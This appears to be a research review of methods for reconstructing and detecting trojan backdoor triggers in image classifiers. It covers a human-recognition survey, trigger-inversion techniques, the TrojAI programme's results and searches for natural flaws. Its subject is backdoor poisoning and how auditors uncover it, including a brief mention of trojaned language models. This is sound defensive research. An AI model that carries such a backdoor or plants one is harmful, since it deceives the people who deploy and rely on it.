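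EX-RAY is designed to recognise natural triggers from the network's internal activations. It first looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between pictures of the two classes, say hummingbirds and juncos, make the network swap its labels too. It then finds the set that separates plain hummingbird pictures from the same pictures with the candidate trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the candidate consists of ordinary junco features. Across several TrojAI datasets, this removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but increased the number of missed trojans by up to 30%.

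Most of the images in the survey were not filtered for resemblance to the target class. SNAFUE excludes photographs that the network already associates with that class, and the RFLA methods can penalise patches that resemble it. For TABOR, feature visualisation and adversarial patches, Casper and colleagues kept the images with the best loss, and a picture of the target class can have a very good loss.

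Casper and colleagues do not report how many of the survey's images showed the target class, so the effect of those images on the scores is unknown. The 2024 competition, which used the same network, provides indirect evidence. Tagade and Rumbelow observed that strong natural features obscured the trojans, and all four featured entries included some measure to counter this.

The four natural-feature questions also gave participants no way to report that they saw the target class, because the options included neither that class nor "none of these". If the images for the sandwich trojan had shown a phone, its target class, participants would still have had to choose a food, presumably by colour or outline. For the apple trojan, the target class was "bucket" and one of the wrong options was "bottle". Pictures of a bucket might have led many people to choose "bottle", which could push the score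 below chance.

#### Too many neurons

Casper and colleagues suspected that the pictures of ten inner neurons contained distractions, which may have affected the scores. With the CPPN prior, the inner neurons' pictures led to five scores above the guessing range, five within it and two below. The target neuron's pictures led to seven above, none within and five below. People seem to have agreed less when the ten pictures were unrelated than when all ten showed the same neuron. This comparison can't show that distraction was the cause, because the trigger may also have been missing from the inner neurons' pictures.

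#### SNAFUE's missing photographs

SNAFUE returned only two of the four patch triggers when Casper and colleagues added them to its collection, so gaps in the collection are not the only reason for its low scores on these triggers.

Casper and colleagues do not explain the two misses. The synthetic patches that guide the search may have activated the network differently from the planted triggers. Alternatively, SNAFUE's filter against the target class may have caused the misses. It might well discard a picture filled by the smiley face or the clownfish, since those two trojans work on any picture. The green star and the strawberry should be less affected because their trojans also need a wallet or a red wolf. Casper and colleagues give only the number of misses, but checking which two triggers were missing would be an easy test of the filter explanation.

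Abad and colleagues found that patterns that look quite different to people can activate the same trojan, so even a reconstruction that reliably activates a trojan may not resemble the planted trigger.

### Why styles are harder

Style triggers account for a third of all the scores but more than half of the scores below chance. Four of the nine methods make or choose patches, which change only part of a picture.

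The limits of patches can't fully explain the low scores on style trojans. The four versions of feature visualisation and the modified TABOR can change the whole image, but they averaged only 15% on the four styles, compared with 13% for the patch methods. A patch can also show a texture, since a small square of wood grain still looks like wood. SNAFUE could draw on a catalogue of surfaces and materials that must have included wood, yet only 21% of participants chose wood grain after seeing its selection.

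#### Searching in the latents

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang and colleagues replaced the fixed pattern they had criticised with a search partly in the network's latents. They divided the network into a part $A$, which turns a picture into latents, and a part $B$, which turns latents into an output. In networks with six kinds of trojan, they found that most pictures containing a trigger produced similar values on the neurons involved in the trojan, whatever else the pictures showed.

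Their method looks for a transformation $F$, which a second neural network applies to the whole picture, together with a mask $m$ that selects the neurons. It minimises

$$\ell\Big(y_t,\; B\big((1-m)\odot A(x) + m \odot t\big)\Big), \qquad t = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\big[m \odot A(F(x))\big],$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, $y_t$ is the target class and $x$ runs over clean pictures. The method takes the latents of a clean picture and replaces the selected ones with the values that $F$ typically produces there. The loss is low if this is enough to make the network output the target class.

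The search requires the transformed picture to stay close to the original, the selected latents to have similar values across pictures, and the mask to be small, covering 5% of the latents by default. $F$ can change different pixels in different pictures, as style transfer does.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on 20 trojaned and 20 clean networks for each of several attacks, using small pictures in ten classes. When the trigger was an image filter, the method correctly classified 93% of the networks as trojaned or clean. TABOR classified 53% correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing. K-Arm, another method that searches for a pattern of pixels, flagged all 20 networks with patch triggers but none of the 20 with filter triggers.

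This is good evidence that assuming a fixed pattern prevents methods from detecting style-like trojans. It is weaker evidence about the survey, because Wang and colleagues did not ask anyone to name the filter from the transformed pictures. The limit on how far $F$ may change a picture also suits a mild filter better than the survey's more drastic styles.

#### The cost of a more flexible search

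A search that allows any transformation has more ways to find something irrelevant. *UNICORN* (2023) warns that reconstructing a trigger without further constraints yields general transformations that aren't specific to the planted trojan. This is much the same problem as the junco's beak, but with changes to the whole picture instead of patches. UNICORN therefore requires the transformed pictures to produce a particular value along the latent direction the trojan uses.

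Such a remedy depends on separating the trojan's features from ordinary ones, which can also go wrong. A method called BTI-DBF begins by looking for a mask $m$ over the latents $a$ that keeps the ordinary features and leaves out the planted ones. With $B$ again standing for the rest of the network and $y$ for the true label, it minimises

$$\ell\big(y, B(m \odot a)\big) - \ell\big(y, B((1-m)\odot a)\big).$$

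The first term is small when the latents the mask keeps are enough to give the right label. The second rewards masks whose excluded latents give a wrong label. *BAN* (2024) points out that nothing limits the size of the mask, so the easiest solution is a mask of almost all ones, which leaves almost nothing in the part that was supposed to contain the trojan. Any trigger reconstructed from this split would start from the wrong features.

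*InverTune* (2025), which proposes a defence for CLIP-like models, claims however that the older approach, using a mask and a pattern, can reconstruct even transformations of the whole picture. This is plausible for a faint overlay that is the same on every picture. But jellybeans that follow the outline of each piggy bank differ between pictures, so a fixed pattern can at best give an average of their textures, which may not look like jellybeans.

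Nobody has yet tested whether people would recognise these styles even in a perfect reconstruction.

### Usable images that people misread

The best documented case of people overlooking a clue is the fork trojan. Participants chose "bowl", apparently because of the spaghetti in RFLA-Gen's pictures, and missed the tine-like stripes behind it. Only 1% chose "fork", a result so low that a hundred people guessing at random would do as badly only about once in 40,000 trials. Casper suspected that people were biased towards the foreground.

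His account of the picture is persuasive, but the score may have another cause. TABOR's images for the same trojan, which are essentially noise, also scored 1%. The Fourier pictures scored 6% and 10%. People seem to have been reluctant to choose "fork" unless something clearly looked like one, so the stripes might not have led many people to choose it even without the spaghetti.

SNAFUE's ambiguous or very varied sets of photographs cause a similar difficulty. Likewise, Borowski and colleagues found that when people had trouble predicting a network unit's responses, the unit's reference images were often diverse, matched no human concept, or gave conflicting signals about which similarities mattered.

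#### Would experts do better?

Casper expected people who know the methods to do better than the survey's participants, whose results he called "a probable floor, at least on average". When Filan suggested that informed people might be right about half the time, Casper thought they would do better, but said the figure could be higher or lower.

Borowski and colleagues also expected experts to do better, but found no significant difference between experts and non-experts (p = 0.44) on their task with two photographs. They defined experts as people who knew feature visualisation or at least the type of network involved.

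The comparison had only 23 participants, too few to rule out a modest advantage for experts. The task may also have given experts little chance to use what they know. Matching a synthetic picture to one of two photographs mostly requires noticing resemblance, whereas Casper's reading of the fork pictures depends on knowing which parts to discount. His view that experts would do better at naming triggers is therefore still a conjecture.

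How researchers present the images might matter more than training. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw one synthetic image that strongly activated a unit were right 65% of the time. Those who saw nine such images, along with nine that activated the unit as little as possible, were right 72% of the time. Three participants said the weakly activating images had helped them a lot.

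The trojan survey showed ten images for each method but nothing to compare them with. Images made by the same method for the same target class in a clean network would be a useful comparison. If spaghetti appeared in both sets but stripes appeared only in the trojaned network's images, a viewer could ignore the spaghetti and focus on the stripes.

### Options that steer the answer

Participants had to choose one of eight options even if none fitted, so their answers depended partly on the list. This can make a method appear successful when it has failed. Casper and colleagues suspect this happened with TABOR's noisy images on some of the style triggers, and its 45% score on jellybeans may be an example.

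#### The dispute over adversarial images

Psychologists had already argued about this problem using images that look meaningless to people but networks classify confidently. In one experiment in Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), 200 people saw eight images resembling coloured television static. They were then shown a label, such as "robin", with five photographs of robins, and chose the image that matched it. They matched each of the eight images more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Zhou and Firestone concluded from this and seven other experiments that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify and misclassify.

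In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and the network. Zhou and Firestone had mainly reported the percentage of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, which can be high even when each person usually disagrees with it. In the two experiments with 48 possible labels, about 90% of people counted as agreeing with the network, but the average person chose its label for only about 10% of the images. For the static images, the average was 29%.

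The trojan survey reports the share of right answers directly, so it doesn't have this counting problem. But people scored 29% on images that look almost like pure static, more than double the chance level, which was the same as in the trojan survey. TABOR's 28% on the jaguar style and 32% on elephant skin are therefore weak evidence that anyone recognised the trigger.

#### Changing only the list

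Dujmović and colleagues then tested the effect of the options directly. They showed people ten of the images with four labels each, one of which was the network's. For one group of 100 people, they drew the three wrong labels at random from the original 48. For another group of 100, they made the task harder by choosing labels for things that shared an obvious visual feature with the image. For example, one image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". The second group's wrong labels for it were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can include a similar shape and colour.

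People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random and 28.5% when they were similar, against a chance level of 25%. The images were identical, so the change in wrong labels caused the 21-point drop. People seem to have used colour and outline to eliminate options, which works only if the wrong options look different.

Agreement with the network also depended on which images people saw. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used a preliminary study to pick the most and least representative of five images for each of ten classes. Agreement was well above chance for the most representative images and significantly below chance for the least representative, even though the same procedure had produced both sets and the network classified both as the same objects. Casper and colleagues chose their ten images for each trojan by the network's response, which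 doesn't rule out images like the least representative ones.

The trojan survey's wrong options were also meant to resemble the trigger, which should have lowered scores in the same way as the harder list, though more for the doughnut than for the apple. Nobody repeated the survey with different options, so the size of the effect on any score is unknown. Experts might do better than the participants with the same images and options, but Casper's "floor" may not hold for people without a list, who might do much worse.

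#### A rough baseline for each question

The three least successful methods give some idea of how people answer when the images are of little help. TABOR and the two Fourier versions scored 28%, 30% and 35% on the jaguar style, but only 3%, 1% and 2% on wood grain. All three methods may have picked up a trace of the jaguar, but it seems more likely that people who see fine coloured detail tend to choose a spotted coat over wood grain.

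Some results look different when compared with these scores instead of with 12.5%. Target CPPN's 21% on the jaguar is above the guessing range but lower than the scores of all three weak methods. RFLA-Perturb's 26% and SNAFUE's 21% on wood grain are low compared with their scores on natural features, but they are at least ten times the average of the three weak methods, so some participants may really have seen wood in those images.

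These baselines are rough because the three methods' images differ from trojan to trojan and may contain faint traces of some triggers. Asking 100 people the same twelve questions about pictures of random noise would give better baselines.

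## What the scores show about finding an unknown trojan

Even with a measured baseline for each question, the survey's scores would measure performance on an easier task than an auditor's. An auditor inspects a network that somebody else trained, without knowing whether it contains a trojan, which classes a trojan would involve, or whether people would recognise the trigger. The auditor also has no list of answers to choose from. Casper and colleagues knew their network contained trojans and made each set of images for a target class they had chosen themselves. For the class-universal trojans, five of the nine methods also used pictures of the right source class. The triggers were things that members of the public would recognise, and the right answer was always among the eight options.

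The researchers also knew what type of trigger each method had to find, so they could give TABOR a uniform mask for the style trojans and an adjustable one for the rest. *BEAGLE* (2023) argues that trigger reconstruction generally depends on such knowledge. Methods such as TABOR and Neural Cleanse do very well on the attacks they were designed for, but they need loss functions and settings that suit the attack, and they become ineffective when its details are unknown. An auditor who lacked this knowledge would have to run both versions of TABOR on every class and would not know which set of images to trust.

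### Searching a thousand classes

For each trojan and method, Casper and colleagues made 100 images and kept the best ten. Doing the same for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would produce 100,000 images, and a person would look at 10,000 of them. At half a minute for each set of ten, this would take a little over eight hours, which is tedious but feasible.

Class-universal trojans are much harder to cover, because the auditor has to guess the source class too. There are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ordered pairs of classes, so at the same pace one person would need about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work, to look at all the images.

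Computing time grows in the same way. According to *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), Neural Cleanse needs more than 55 hours to check one ImageNet network for universal trojans, or about 3.3 minutes per class. If each pair of classes took as long, checking them all on the same machine would take more than six years. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that on smaller problems, Neural Cleanse took about 2 seconds per sample for handwritten digits, 75 for traffic signs and 250 for faces. A screening step that does not check every class took about half a second even for faces.

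Shortcuts can discard the right class, as happened in a TrojAI network with 14 classes. A scanner with a ten-minute limit kept only the five most promising classes after ten optimisation steps and dropped the true target class, whose reconstructed trigger was still larger than most of the others. K-Arm reduces this risk by working on one class at a time and choosing the next partly at random, favouring classes whose triggers are small or shrinking quickly. Reese and colleagues report that it cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS. If those savings carried over to the 999,000 pairs, the scan would take between about three weeks and nearly two and a half years instead of six years.

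More computers can solve that problem, but they can't supply a figure that the survey didn't measure. Every question was about a class with a trojan, so the scores measure how often people recognise a trigger when there is one to find. Nobody measured how often people would see a suspicious object in the images for an ordinary class. Suppose a network has one trojan, a viewer names its trigger with probability $s$, and the images for each of the other 999 classes lead the viewer to suspect some irrelevant object with probability $q$. The share of the viewer's suspicions that are correct is then roughly

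$$\frac{s}{s + 999\,q}.$$

Let $s$ be 0.47, the average for RFLA-Perturb. This is generous, because the auditor has no list of options to choose from. If $q$ is 1%, the auditor has about ten false suspicions, and about 1 suspicion in 22 is correct. If $q$ is 5%, the auditor has about 50 false suspicions, and fewer than 1 in 100 is correct.

A false suspicion takes little computation to check. The auditor can paste a photograph of the suspected object into 50 pictures, as SNAFUE does, and count how often the label changes. For 50 suspicions, this takes 2,500 runs of the network. The check doesn't distinguish a planted trojan from an accidental flaw, but an auditor who wants a reliable network will want to know about both.

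A program can also narrow down the classes before anyone looks at an image. The method in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) synthesises a change to a picture for each possible target class, then adds the same change to other clean pictures. The change for the true target class is highly effective on those pictures too, while changes for ordinary classes hardly ever work on them. This test probably wouldn't work on patches like the toaster patch by Brown and colleagues, which worked in new scenes even though the network had no trojan.

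Even the entrants who named the 2024 competition's hidden triggers knew the four target classes in advance, so they didn't have to search the other 996.

### The case for planting trojans

Casper and colleagues presented their benchmark as a fair way to compare tools for interpreting networks, not as a simulated audit. Researchers had mostly evaluated these tools with improvised tests. In his 2024 MIT thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper argues that the lack of clear and consistent criteria for judging how well tools work in practice has held the field back.

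Experimenters who plant a trojan know the right answer. The trigger is also absent from or rare in ordinary test data, so the task resembles finding a fault that a test set would miss. Casper and colleagues consider this essential because, if the user already has photographs that reveal the fault, looking at how the network handles them may work as well as any interpretability tool.

The competition's organisers described the benchmark as a basic sanity check, and a low score seems best read as failing that check. Running a method on the correct target class and picking the best ten of 100 images gives it a good chance of success. If people still can't recognise an everyday object from a list of eight, an auditor without that help is unlikely to do better with the same images. A high score shows only that the method has passed this check. For example, RFLA-Perturb's 98% for the fork doesn't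 show that an auditor would have thought to examine the cicada class.

### Whether real flaws are harder to find

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their results rest on 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions, and may be sensitive to the survey's design. They add that three types of trigger can't represent every kind of feature that makes a network fail. They also say that poisoning tends to create a strong association between trigger and output, so finding trojans "may be a much easier challenge than real-world debugging". They are therefore unsure how far failure on the benchmark counts as evidence against a tool.

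Not all of these concessions favour the tools. If planted trojans are easier to find than real flaws, failing to find them counts more against a tool. The small number of trojans and the narrow range of triggers are better reasons for leniency. A tool may also fail the survey even though its images represent the network accurately. For example, insect wings in the images for "cicada" correctly show something the network uses, but they don't raise the tool's score. Failure therefore doesn't prove that the images are wrong about the network or that the tool would be useless for another kind of fault. For the style triggers, it doesn't even prove that the images failed to show the style.

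Some evidence on how much a trojan's strength matters comes from studies of automatic detectors and text models, rather than people and image models. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detectors on networks whose trojans worked less reliably than the programme normally required. On question-answering models, the detectors did almost as well as before, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. On 12 large language models, the results varied widely. Four detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the strong trojans, but in the worst case performance on the weaker ones fell to roughly the level of guessing. In the survey, weaker trojans were not harder for people to identify.

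Flaws that arise in ordinary training may also differ in kind from planted ones. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural equivalents of 20 types of planted trojan in 56 normally trained models from the internet, and found 315. Existing scanners, built for planted trojans, detected at most 65 of them, about one in five. This is partly because Tao and colleagues searched for all 20 types, while a scanner that assumes a small patch can't be expected to find a flaw involving the whole image. An auditor has the same problem, since nobody can say beforehand which type of flaw to look for.

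### What the TrojAI programme concluded

TrojAI worked on the auditor's first task, deciding whether a network contains a trojan. In their final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. It performed acceptably in more than half of them. Weight analysis, the main alternative, is faster but became much less effective on large, complex models.

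Trigger inversion takes a lot of computation and careful tuning, and it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It can struggle when several triggers lead to the same target class or when the trigger resembles ordinary data. The slowness of the search is at least partly an engineering problem. In one round on object detection, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per network, when the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner designed for the task, finished in a few hundred seconds.

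False alarms were harder to eliminate. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Researchers in the programme suspected that these networks had natural weaknesses resembling trojans, so they optimised patches against both clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers from a later stage of the programme. They varied the size of the patches and placed some on the sign and others in the background. Large patches easily fooled both kinds of network.

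Small patches on the sign, which matched the planted triggers in size and position, gave a more useful result. Some fooled trojaned networks more than 80% of the time. Where the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these successful patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and most of the recovered triggers looked similar to the originals. So optimisation from scratch can produce a recognisable trigger, at least for simple polygons when the search starts with the right size and position. After the researchers excluded the patches that overlapped with planted trojans, clean and trojaned networks gave similar results. They concluded that natural weaknesses exist but are generally less severe than planted ones.

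A detector's score gives an auditor a reason to worry but little idea of what to do next. Reese and colleagues therefore see reconstruction as useful beyond detection, because it yields a "human-analyzable artifact" as evidence of the trojan. They add that these artefacts are often hard to interpret, which makes debugging and repair difficult and was the reason for developing FEUD. They still list, as future research, methods that present findings in a form that human operators can interpret and use to guide repairs. Repair is also an unsolved problem, since none of the programme's methods could guarantee that a trojan was completely gone.

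### Synthesised images and flaws nobody planted

Some recent work applies image synthesis to networks that nobody has poisoned, as the tests of SNAFUE did in 2022. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, and visualised the five inner features most active for the class "dog sled". None of the five includes a sled. The flaw is real, but the dataset they used had already labelled all five features as spurious, so DEXTER only confirmed it. They also asked 100 online participants to compare such pictures with heatmaps of the areas the classifier responded to. The participants judged what kind of similarity they saw and didn't have to find a flaw. DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class to optimise its sentences, or roughly a week for all of ImageNet on one machine.

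Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, came closer to an open search. They looked for pictures that make a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, report an object that isn't there. A diffusion model generates a picture $x$, and the method adjusts the diffusion model's input to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{yes}}(x) - \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(x)\big).$$

Here $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether it can see, for example, a leopard, and $p_{\text{det}}$ is a separate object detector's confidence that a leopard is present. The second term stops the search from just drawing a leopard. Real cicadas cause the same problem in a search for the fork trojan. The method then searches a collection of billions of real photographs for ones similar to the generated pictures, and keeps those for which the model answers "yes" and the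 detector finds no leopard. Finally, it checks whether more photographs of the same kind cause the same error.

Augustin and colleagues ran the search for 380 objects on three models, without knowing in advance which objects would cause errors, and found more than 19,000 groups of misleading photographs. One model falsely detected leopards in photographs of beads, and another detected dams in images of cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench. When the researchers searched for false dams using only a language model's written suggestions, they found four groups of photographs, all of waterfalls or stretches of water. They found ten groups when they used the synthesised pictures, including the frogs and the feet, which people would be unlikely to think of testing.

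Fine-tuning one of the models on the misleading photographs, together with correct examples, raised its accuracy on a separate test of such errors from 56% to 68%. An auditor could therefore use these findings to partly repair the model.

The search was automatic. People checked a sample of 3,800 photographs and found that 5% did contain the object and another 8% were ambiguous. They saw real photographs, already grouped by theme, and knew which object the model had wrongly detected. Augustin and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could have named the beads or the frogs from the synthesised pictures alone. The method also needs real photographs of whatever causes the error, so it might find a fork trojan but would probably miss a smiley face with blurred edges.
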